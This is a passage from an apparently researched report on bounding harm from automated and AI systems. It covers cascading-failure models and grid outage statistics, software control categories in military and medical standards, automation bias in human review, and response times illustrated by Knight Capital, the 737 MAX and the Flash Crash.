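The average total grows slowly at first, then very fast as λ approaches 1. The formula for the spread of sizes around that average comes from *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004), which used the model to study blackouts. For each value of λ, the probability of a larger cascade falls exponentially beyond a characteristic size.

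| λ | Average total failures from one | Size beyond which cascades quickly become rare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 190 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 20,000 |

At λ = 1, cascades have no characteristic size. Their sizes follow a *power law*, in which doubling the size of a cascade always divides its probability by the same number, here about 2.8. Only the size of the network limits how large they can get. When λ is above 1, a cascade may still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until there is nothing left to break.

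Typical harm, expected harm and the ceiling are far apart in a network of 1,000 components with λ = 1. According to the formula, when one component fails, the total number of failed components is no more than two about half the time, but the average is about 50. All 1,000 components fail roughly once in 40 times, and these cases account for half of the average. An engineer who had seen only the first ten failures would probably think the network was very safe.

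The model makes the strong assumptions that each failure causes further failures independently of the others, that the number it causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of rare, independent events), that λ stays the same from stage to stage, and that there are always plenty of working components left to fail. It also treats every component as equally important and leaves out what people and machines do to stop a blackout, such as cutting off some customers to relieve the rest of the grid. Dobson and colleagues say that many real cascades stop well short of the whole network, possibly for such reasons.

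### What outage records show

Utilities record when each transmission line goes out of service, so researchers can estimate λ from real events. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, used 8,864 outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They treated a gap of more than an hour between outages as the start of a new cascade, and one of more than a minute as the start of a new stage within it. This gave 5,227 cascades, and the longest had 110 stages.

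Dividing all the later outages by all the outages that could have caused them gives an average λ of 0.29, but λ rose as cascades went on. The 6,254 initial outages led to 1,143 in the next stage, a ratio of 0.18. The ratio then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 before levelling off at around 0.75, though few cascades lasted long enough to measure the later stages well. At a constant λ of 0.18, each outage results in about 1.2 outages in total, counting itself, and at 0.75 it results in four. The average mostly reflects the many cascades that stopped immediately, so it understates how readily outages spread once a cascade is under way.

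A constant λ would therefore greatly underestimate how often the worst cascades occur. If λ stayed at 0.29 at every stage, fewer than two cascades in 100,000 would reach a tenth stage. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, Dobson (2018) found that about one in 200 did, based on a 14-year record of 6,687 cascades. During storms, the proportion was about one in 27.

These figures describe what happened on the grid but don't prove what caused it. The method groups outages by time alone, so if a storm breaks several lines separately within an hour, they count as one cascade. In *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, Ren and Dobson (2008), who had tried the method on a smaller grid, state that the model does not claim that each failure causes the ones it "produces". It only has to match the totals, which it did on both grids.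 They also found that estimating λ and using it to calculate the chance of a large cascade took about a tenth as much data as waiting to observe enough large cascades, although the calculation is only as accurate as the model.

Distance gives only limited protection from failures that spread through a power grid. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, traced the same 14 years of outages across a map of the network. In 84 per cent of cascades, nothing failed after the first stage. Where failures did spread, 60 per cent of the steps went to a line that was neither the same line nor one of its neighbours. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of line, and one in eight covered more than 400. A controller's domain on such a grid can therefore include places far from anything it switches.

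The number of lines lost is also a poor guide to the harm. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) finds that, for large events on one utility's distribution system (the lower-voltage network that delivers power to homes and businesses), both the number of outages and the customer minutes lost follow power laws. Customer minutes are the number of customers multiplied by the time each is without power. Doubling the number of outages makes an event of at least that size about 2.5 times less likely. Doubling the customer minutes lost makes it only about 1.8 times less likely, so the harm grows faster than its probability falls.

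A curve that flat has no finite average. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) therefore recommends averaging the logarithm of the cost instead, and *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) raises similar doubts about using average costs at all. A real utility has a limited number of customers, so its average cost is finite, but that average depends heavily on the largest possible cost. Calculating the expected harm for such a system therefore requires knowing the largest harm it can cause.

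### When two networks depend on each other

A branching process treats the grid as one network, but power stations rely on computers for control, and the computers rely on the power stations for electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled the effects of this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010). They took two networks with random links and paired each node in one with a node in the other, so that neither could work without its partner. They also assumed that a node fails if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network.

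They then removed some nodes at random from the first network. The partners of those nodes stop working, which breaks off pieces of the second network. The nodes in those pieces stop too, which makes their partners in the first network fail, and the failures spread back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

Linking the networks makes them much easier to destroy. If each node has four links on average, a single random network keeps a connected core until about 75 per cent of its nodes are gone, but a linked pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. In general, the fraction of nodes that must survive is 1/*k* for a single network and 2.4554/*k* for a linked pair, where *k* is the average number of links. The linked pair also collapses suddenly. The core of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing, but in the linked pair about 31 per cent of the nodes are still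 working just before the threshold and practically none just after it. Operators who judged the danger by how much was still running would get hardly any warning.

A single network with a few hubs that have very many links stands up well to random failures, because a random failure will probably miss the hubs. But hubs make linked networks more vulnerable to random failures, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

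The model shows that two networks can each be robust alone but fragile together, so an analyst who examines only one will underestimate how far a failure can go. Its thresholds are not forecasts for any real grid, because engineers don't pair power stations with computers at random, part of a grid can often keep running after it separates from the rest, and the model ignores the overloads that spread real failures.

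AI systems can become part of such a loop. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of AI that controls the water supply for cooling data centres, which in turn run AI systems. A fault in the water controller could disable other systems that have nothing to do with water. They expect AI to pose less severe risks where it works in a closed environment or has few connections to other systems. They offer no measurements to support this judgement, but one would expect the same from the network models.

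### How buffers and separation help

A buffer is spare capacity that absorbs a disturbance before it causes another failure. In the branching model, suppose each failure overloads two other components on average. If every overloaded component fails, λ is 2 and the cascade can run through the whole network. If spare capacity means that only 40 per cent of the overloaded components fail, λ is 0.8 and a cascade averages five failures in total. At 30 per cent, λ is 0.6 and the average is 2.5. Running a grid close to its limits raises λ, because a heavily loaded line sends more power elsewhere when it fails and the other lines have less room to take it.

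Separation lowers λ by reducing the number of components that a failure can reach. It also works for linked networks. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review with the same title as the *Nature* paper, consider networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network, for example because some of the computers have emergency power supplies. The networks still collapsed suddenly when 80 per cent of the nodes were dependent, but when only 10 per cent were, they declined gradually, much as a single network does.

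The stage at which protection acts in a cascade also matters. Dobson and Carreras calculated how a small reduction in λ at each stage would change the number of large cascades, and found that reductions in the early stages helped most. A cascade that stops after one or two stages never reaches the point where each outage leads to four more.

Spare capacity makes a total collapse less likely, perhaps extremely unlikely, but it does not reduce the largest possible harm, because all 1,000 components are still connected and could still fail. Only complete separation does that. If an operator divides the network into ten equal parts with no connection between them, a failure that starts in one part can bring down at most 100 components. The separation has to be physical, because a switch that should open in an emergency might not work, just as the backup cooling system might not.

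### Whether anyone can know the ceiling in advance

Williams and Yampolskiy admit that the maximum damage is very difficult to predict before an accident, and one of their examples supports this. They applied the adversary test to the Roomba, a small robot that vacuums floors. They thought a hostile controller might knock over some furniture or drive the robot downstairs or into water, causing a loss of a few hundred dollars at most. They later had to add a footnote because a similar robot had done more harm than they had thought possible. It had tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

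The two researchers who got the vacuum cleaner wrong thought of bad things that might happen and picked the worst. That method can only show that the largest possible harm is at least that bad, so their mistake doesn't mean it is hopeless to look for an upper bound for a grid controller. An upper bound requires identifying a quantity that limits the harm by every route, including routes nobody has thought of. For example, an engineer can know that a tank holding two tonnes of chlorine cannot release three without imagining how it might leak. Such a limit also holds against an adversary more capable than any human, while an estimate based on a human's likely plans may not.

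Turning the quantity into a measure of harm requires further assumptions, and for an upper bound they should all be pessimistic: the wind blows towards the town, everyone is at home, nobody gets a warning and the emergency response fails. Perrow says these conditions rarely occur together, so the result will be far worse than any likely accident. That is acceptable because the bound is only meant to rule out anything worse. For the vacuum cleaner, we would start from the strength of the motor and the energy in the battery, and work out what they could do to any person, animal or object within the robot's reach. The resulting bound might be much too high, but it would have covered the case of the sleeper's hair.

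The bound also depends on a complete list of what the system's outputs connect to, and that list can go out of date. If the company in the first example gives its bidding bot a credit card, the $500 limit no longer holds, even though the bot's software and task are the same. Somebody has to recheck the limit whenever a connection changes.

For some systems, this method produces a bound that is true but not very useful. Unless the operator of a grid controller can show that part of the grid is physically separate, the only safe bound is the loss of the whole grid and everything that cannot run without it. The operator can still use outage records and estimates of λ to argue that such a loss is very unlikely, but this does not lower the bound, and the argument needs evidence from the stressed conditions in which λ is highest.

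## Advice, limited control and full control

An AI system's *actuator authority* is what it can do without a person's approval, and within what limits. How much of a domain's largest possible harm the system can cause by itself depends on this authority. An actuator is a device that turns a signal into movement, such as a motor or a valve, but the idea also applies to software that pays bills or deletes files. A description of a system's authority should also include who must approve the actions it can't take alone.

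A grid controller might be allowed to switch any of 40 transmission lines, one every ten minutes, without anyone's approval. The grid's operator can change each of these three conditions separately. If the controller may switch only three lines that supply one district, it still acts alone, but there are fewer places where it could start a cascade. If it may switch all 40 but an engineer has to confirm each switch, it can affect many lines but has little independence. Aguirre's "autonomy" mainly concerns approval, so two systems that he would call equally autonomous can have very different authority.

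### From information to unsupervised action

Software for people with diabetes could have four levels of authority. It could show a patient's recent blood sugar readings. It could recommend a dose of insulin and leave the patient to inject it. It could set an insulin pump itself after giving the patient a minute to cancel. Or it could run the pump all night while the patient sleeps.

The biggest change is from a system that recommends an action to one that acts unless a person vetoes it, because the action then goes ahead if the person does nothing. A patient who is distracted or asleep will not follow a bad recommendation, but also will not stop the system from giving a bad dose.

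The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators that tries to align its members' approaches, uses a similar scale. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. Software is *non-autonomous* if a user considers its output before deciding what to do. It is *supervised* if its output takes effect without approval while a user watches and can stop it. *Conditionally autonomous* software acts alone only in some cases, and *autonomous* software affects the next clinical step without any user intervening.

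IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy is software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. The most dangerous error is to call a diseased patient normal, and because the clinician never sees those cases, the software has full authority over the patients it could harm most.

### A military standard for software control

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard practice for system safety, rates software by the severity of the accidents it could contribute to and by how much control it has over the hardware. For hardware, the standard uses severity and likelihood, but it replaces likelihood for software because past data cannot be used to predict how often a single software function will fail.

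An accident is *catastrophic* if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, cause significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A *critical* accident could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost at least $1 million. A *marginal* accident could injure someone badly enough that they miss a day's work, or cost at least $100,000. Anything smaller is *negligible*.

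The standard then sorts software into five control categories. The numbers on the right of this table are the *software criticality index*, which runs from 1 for the most critical software to 5 for software that has nothing to do with safety.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can intervene in time to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
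| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards in either case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
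| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how thoroughly developers must examine the software. At index 1 they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they can omit the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also omit the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires none of this work. If the developers leave out the work required at index 1, the program's manager must either pay for it or seek formal acceptance of a high risk.

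Category 2 includes software that only displays information. If an operator has to act on a warning at once to prevent a death, a program that fails to show the warning gets index 1, the same as a program that controls the equipment with no possible intervention. The standard thus does not treat software as less critical just because it only gives advice. The index depends on whether anything else would prevent the accident if the advice were wrong or missing.

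The severity scale is less helpful for deciding whether a failure would stay local, because its top category, catastrophic, starts at one death or $10 million in losses. A robot that could crush a warehouse worker and a controller that could black out a region both fall into that category. Someone using the table would still need a separate estimate of the largest possible harm.

The checks for index 1 are also poorly suited to neural networks. Analysing code can reveal a mistake in an ordinary program, but a network's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters. Developers could read every line of the surrounding code, complete the required analysis, and still know little about how the network, the part most likely to behave unexpectedly, will respond to an unusual input.

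### Placing an AI warning system

*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes an AI system for stations that fuel ships with liquid hydrogen. The system predicts whether, within the next 200 seconds, leaking hydrogen will reach the lowest concentration at which it can burn. The warning gives operators a chance to contain the leak. If the gas reaches that concentration, a separate system automatically shuts the station down.

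The AI system seems to belong in category 4, because the automatic shutdown should prevent an accident even if the operators never receive a warning. An explosion could kill people, so the system's index would be 3. Without the automatic shutdown, the operators would have to act on the warning immediately, and the same AI system would be in category 2, with an index of 1.

A stricter analyst might choose category 3 and index 2, because a warning about an explosion is information for a critical decision. But category 3 assumes several independent safeguards for each hazard, and the station may have only the one shutdown system. So even with clear definitions, the classification depends on how many other protections the analyst is willing to rely on, as it did with the backup cooling in the nuclear example.

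### Counting the safeguards

In *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (2018), Smith, a safety engineer, proposes a way to make the classification less subjective. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident. Smith assumes that the software always fails, then calculates how likely an accident is, so the result depends entirely on the other safeguards. For illustration, he assumes that a hardware safeguard fails once in 10,000 times and an operator once in 1,000.

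| What must fail besides the software | Probability of an accident | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| An operator who should act on a warning | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Two independent hardware safeguards | 1 in 100 million | 2 or 3 |
| Three independent hardware safeguards | 1 in 1 trillion | 3 |

He also tried the method on a fictitious missile launcher. When he assumed that its software and firmware were both certain to fail, the probability of an accidental launch was about one in a million, which put the software in category 2.

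Category 2 covers a wide range of risk. It includes both software whose mistakes only an operator can catch and software backed by two hardware safeguards. By Smith's figures, which rest on assumed failure rates, an accident is 100,000 times more likely with the first kind.

Smith advises developers who want a lower category to consider adding hardware controls or having an operator verify what the software does. A lower category can also save money, since developers may not need the code analysis. This encourages them to add real safeguards, but also to add an operator whose approval means little, and the fault tree makes all operators look equally reliable.

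### Whether the military standard has changed

The Department of Defense has amended the standard but does not appear to have replaced it. The amended edition, Change 1 (Air Force, *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023), came out on 27 September 2023. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), Change 1 met part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. A working group had also found 62 gaps in the standard and given each a priority. The group could recommend a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, or the adoption of standards from outside government.

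The control categories were still in use in May 2026. An Air Force supplement (2026) relabels them A to E for one of its test centres and keeps Change 1 as its reference. The centre also treats "serious" risks as high, so its version is somewhat stricter.

### The table for medical software

IMDRF (2014) published a simpler table for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. Its rows describe the patient's condition, and its columns describe how much the medical decision relies on the software. Software in Category IV can affect patients the most.

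| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software *treats or diagnoses* if someone will use its output for immediate or near-term action, or if it delivers therapy through a connected device. It *drives* care if it helps with a diagnosis or treatment, or guides the choice of the next step. It *informs* care if it offers options or collects information without prompting immediate or near-term action.

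An AI system that examines brain scans after a stroke, to tell a blocked blood vessel from a bleeding one, belongs in category IV. The condition is critical, and doctors need a fast and accurate answer before they choose a treatment. IMDRF puts software that diagnoses a skin growth as malignant or benign in the same category. Software that photographs a growth and monitors its size, to supplement what a doctor already knows, is in category III. Both skin programs deal with the same disease, but doctors rely less on the second.

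The columns do not show whether a person approves the output. The stroke scan program and an insulin program connected to a pump both "treat or diagnose", although a doctor may read the scan result before doing anything, while the insulin program may act at once. IMDRF puts a program that calculates an insulin dose for a patient to consider in category II. If the same program controlled a pump, it would move to the first column and become category III, the same category as a program that diagnosed a serious illness and left the treatment to a doctor.

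The degrees of autonomy in IMDRF's 2025 document help to fill this gap. The document supplements the 2014 table and covers more software, including programs inside medical machines. It also asks manufacturers to describe where an output goes, how late in a patient's care it arrives, and how well users can understand the reasons for it. But IMDRF presents these as matters to consider, so they do not automatically move software to a higher category.

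The two schemes also treat connections differently. In the medical table, a program keeps its own category even when a hospital connects it to other devices or makes it a module of a larger system. *MIL-STD-882E* calls for engineers to reassess old software when they include it in a larger group of systems, because it might contribute to accidents that were impossible before. The military approach is better suited to judging whether failures stay local, because a program that was harmless by itself may become dangerous when another machine starts to act on its output.

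### How a system gains authority

Developers can also give a system more authority without giving it a new task. At first, DeepMind's system for cooling Google's data centres recommended equipment settings, and human operators decided whether to apply them. Google later let the system adjust the equipment directly. In both versions the task was to keep the servers cool while using less energy.

Under the military standard, the advisory version would be in category 4 if the ordinary controls kept the servers from overheating whatever the operators decided. The version with direct control would be in category 2 if independent alarms left time to restore safe settings, and in category 1 if they did not. If the worst outcome were $5 million of damaged equipment, which counts as critical, moving from advice to direct control would change the index from 4 to 2 or 1, and safety testing alone would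 no longer be enough.

The adversary test of Williams and Yampolskiy gives a similar result. An adversary who took over the advisory version would have to get an operator to accept a harmful setting. If the system had direct control, only the remaining limits would constrain the adversary. A minimum coolant flow that separate equipment enforces would still hold, but one written into the AI system's own software might not, because the adversary could change it.

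A system can also gain more authority while the approval arrangements stay the same. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing added it because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS was not a learning system, and its task was very narrow.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how MCAS changed during development. It began as a minor system that would act only in rare situations, when the nose was pointing steeply upwards. Boeing then expanded its authority and made it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it before the aircraft crashed.

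A limit on each command does not limit the total effect of repeated commands. Suppose a program can open a valve by at most 10 per cent of its range at a time, and an operator closes it by 5 per cent of its range between commands. If the valve starts closed, every command stays within the limit, but the nineteenth opens the valve completely. To keep the total small, the designers would have to limit how far the valve can open altogether, or how many commands the program can give before it needs approval.

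Pilots could in principle counteract MCAS, but the ability to intervene is a safeguard only if people can work out what is wrong and act before the damage is done, which depends on how fast the harm arrives. Also, if one faulty sensor reading is enough to trigger a powerful action, the software may work exactly as designed and still crash the aircraft.

Barkett and colleagues blame such developments on the *normalization of deviance*, in which people in an organisation come to accept a risky practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. Because their account draws lessons for AI companies from earlier investigations, it does not prove that AI developers will behave like Boeing, but it does suggest why checking each change separately may not be enough. Several increases in authority can each look modest beside the previous version and still add up to a system that nobody would have approved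 at the start.

### Whether advice is safe

The usual argument for treating advisory systems as safe is that a person decides whether to act on each output, so a wrong output should do harm only if that person also makes a mistake. This holds well when the two mistakes are independent, but *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes them dependent. A person may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

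Suppose software makes 100 wrong recommendations. If reviewers miss one error in 1,000, as in Smith's example, they will let through 0.1 errors on average. If they instead accept 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations because they trust the software, they will let through 40. They will still stop 60 errors, but they will let through 400 times as many as the fault tree implied.

IMDRF warned in 2014 that users may not question an inaccurate output if they lack the skill, or if they have grown used to the software and rely on it too much. Yet its table depends partly on users noticing mistakes. For serious and non-serious conditions, IMDRF reasons that treatment is usually less urgent or less invasive, so the user can detect a wrong recommendation. Extra time makes this possible, but only if the user sees a reason to check.

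Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. Flehmig and colleagues give the example of untrained, inattentive operators who become complacent when they work with a very reliable AI system. An operator who has seen 500 correct warnings in a row has had little practice at recognising a wrong one and has good reason to expect the next to be correct. That trust is reasonable on average, but it is dangerous in the rare case when a warning is wrong, which the company employs the operator to catch.

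To reflect this in a risk assessment, they propose multiplying the usual estimate of risk by a factor between 0 and 2. The factor is below 1 if the AI system is transparent, the operators are competent and the organisation has a strong safety culture, and above 1 if these are missing. They illustrate this with a qualitative comparison of two designs for the hydrogen station, so the scale still needs to be based on measurements. A maximum of 2 also looks low, because in Smith's example, replacing a good operator with one who always accepts the software's output makes an accident 1,000 times more likely.

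A human check is much more useful if the reviewer has independent information. At Three Mile Island, the operators could not have learned that the relief valve had stuck by looking harder at its indicator light. A doctor who sees only an AI system's conclusion has a similar problem, but one who examines the scan first can compare the conclusion with their own reading. An explanation from the AI system may show the doctor where to look, but it is not independent evidence, since the same fault may have produced both the conclusion and the explanation. Even independent evidence may not help much if the system is far more capable than its reviewer.

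The reviewer needs enough time to use that information. The hydrogen system's 200 seconds may be enough for an operator who only has to close a valve, but not for one who must first find the leak. The number of cases also matters. A radiologist who has to approve 60 scans an hour has one minute for each, even if the diseases progress slowly.

People must also be free to disagree without being punished. Barkett and colleagues describe the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, when engineers from Morton Thiokol argued against launching in freezing weather because the seals on the booster rockets might fail. The launch went ahead because, under pressure from a delayed schedule, the burden of proof had reversed, and the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe instead of its supporters showing that it was safe. A hospital can reverse the burden of proof on a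 smaller scale if a doctor has to write a justification for rejecting the software's recommendation but can accept it with one click.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by running realistic exercises, under the normal workload, that include recommendations known to be wrong. The share of these that reviewers accept could replace the assumed rate of operator error in a fault tree. If reviewers reject hardly any of them, the system has more authority than its official category suggests, because its recommendations are in practice decisions.

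## Time to harm and time to respond

Even an attentive, well-informed reviewer can stop an AI system's mistake only if there is time to do so. Human intervention prevents the damage only if the total *response time* is shorter than the *time to harm*, the interval between a wrong output and serious damage:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

Operators at the hydrogen station have at most 200 seconds' warning. Suppose one of them takes 20 seconds to notice the warning, 80 to find the leak, 20 to decide what to do and 50 to close a valve. The total is 170 seconds, which is just quick enough. If the leak is in an awkward place and takes 120 seconds to find, the total is 210 seconds, and the operator is too late despite making no mistakes.

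Engineers already design safety equipment around this comparison. In refineries and chemical works, the *process safety time* runs from a failure in the plant or its controls to the dangerous event that would follow if no safety function acted. Car engineers use the *fault tolerant time interval*, the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a dangerous event if no safety mechanism acted. A safety function that takes longer than the relevant interval cannot protect against that event. Both intervals start with the fault, whereas time to harm starts with the wrong output. A fault can exist for days before it produces a wrong output, which gives anyone able to find it those extra days to respond.

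### Delay, observability, attention and correction

Williams and Yampolskiy list four factors that determine whether people are likely to intervene in time. The first is the delay between the AI system's output and its effect, which they record only as seconds, minutes, hours and so on. The second is observability, or how well people can see the state of the system, scored from 0 for a complete black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings are trivial to understand. The third is attention, or how often or for how long somebody looks at the system. The fourth is correctability, or how easily an operator can deal with a problem after finding it, also scored from 0 to 5.

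A long delay between a fault and the harm it causes helps only if someone can detect the fault. Williams and Yampolskiy describe *bursting*, a problem in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own model of the equipment they control. While the equipment runs steadily, the controller receives too little varied information to keep its model accurate, and the model drifts. The equipment can look normal for a long time before the controller suddenly makes it swing back and forth. The swings supply the missing information, so the controller corrects its model and the equipment settles down. Operators who watch only the equipment can't see the model drifting, and the evidence may disappear before they have understood it.

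How often people check a system matters even when a fault is easy to see. Suppose a fault takes eight hours to cause damage and people need two hours to deal with it, so they must notice it within six. If faults start at random times, a technician who checks the system once a day will catch only a quarter of them in time. Checking twice a day raises the share to half, and checking every six hours catches every visible fault in time.

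All four factors have to be adequate, so a good score on one does not make up for a bad score on another. Williams and Yampolskiy give the Roomba vacuum cleaner the top score for correctability, since its owner can reset it, replace it or clean the floor by hand. But the robot acts within seconds and often works unattended. If it picks up a small valuable object, the owner may not find out until much later, so Williams and Yampolskiy suggest warning owners to check the bag when something goes missing. More generally, they recommend an additional oversight component or a monitoring procedure when the delay is very short and either observability or attention is poor, unless the possible effects are trivial.

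Extra monitoring can also slow people down. Williams and Yampolskiy note that two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island gave conflicting readings, which added to the confusion. They think an AI system is easier to fix if it reports only that something is wrong than if it gives a misleading explanation. A correct explanation shortens diagnosis, but operators who believe a wrong one will spend time on the wrong part of the system.

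### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

When harm builds up steadily, a simple estimate of its size is

loss = rate of loss × response time, up to the consequence ceiling

The US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its order-routing software traded out of control for about 45 minutes. The software was not AI, and its task was very narrow. It split orders from other parts of Knight's trading system into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges and other trading venues. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

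In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran the router, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally stopped trading when a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the function. The new code reused the software flag that had activated Power Peg. On 1 August, orders carrying this flag reached the eighth server, which kept trading long after it had filled them. In total, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

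Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight's $460 million loss comes to about $10 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $50 million if it had stopped the router after five minutes. But the rate was probably not constant, because in one attempted repair Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. If they did this after 20 minutes, for example, and every faulty server lost money equally fast, the first five minutes would have cost only about $10 million. The router also left Knight with some $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and another $3.15 billion that it had sold without owning, so the final loss depended partly on the prices at which Knight got out of these positions after the 45 minutes.

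Some of the harm also spread beyond Knight. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors traded at worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others at better ones.

Knight had a chance to find the fault before it did any damage. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that referred to the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

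After the market opened, senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but the source was hard to identify because the account also collected trades from elsewhere. The monitoring program gave no automatic alerts and did not display each account's limits, and heavy trading made its reports late and inaccurate. Knight had also given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and the router kept trading while they searched for the cause.

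Stopping a system doesn't always require understanding it. If Knight had told its staff to disconnect the router as soon as an account went far over its limit, they could have diagnosed the fault afterwards. The pilots on the two 737 MAX flights had a harder problem, because they had to work out what was pushing the nose down while flying the aircraft.

### How quickly drivers take over

Some cars can drive themselves in certain conditions but need the driver to take over when they reach their limits. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long this takes. The studies measured the time from an alert, or from a visible danger, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of 520 averages from different groups and conditions was 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about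 75 metres in that time.

The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers who had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds on average in one experiment. In another, which gave drivers a 60-second countdown, they took nearly 20. Comparisons within the same study show what made drivers faster or slower:

| Difference in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
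| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Alert with sound, compared with a visual alert only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of practice has better support. It suggests that experiments with repeated takeovers underestimate how long drivers would take to respond in a real emergency, which is likely to be their first.

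Drivers also took longer to react when they had more time, averaging 3.95 seconds when urgency was low and 2.25 seconds when it was high. The slowest averages therefore do not measure how fast people could have reacted if they had needed to.

A car's designer needs to know how long slow drivers take, as well as the average. The 520 average takeover times have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but this measures variation between groups and conditions, not between individual drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some individuals could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions with slower averages (a correlation of 0.82). In the experiment with the 60-second countdown,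 the standard deviation between drivers was 9.3 seconds.

Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 50 would then need more than seven seconds, so a seven-second warning would be too short for them even though it is more than twice the average takeover time. According to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss, anything under seven seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds seems adequate.

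Real response times may well be longer than these figures suggest. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. The measurement usually starts with an alert, so it leaves out the time the car takes to detect a fault. It ends with the driver's first action, so a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane is recorded as having responded in two seconds.

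### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The official study is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index.

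The sale was carried out by a computer program that aimed to sell contracts at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. When the fund had once made a similar sale partly by hand, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes.

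The price fell about 3 per cent in the four minutes from 2:41. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7 per cent.

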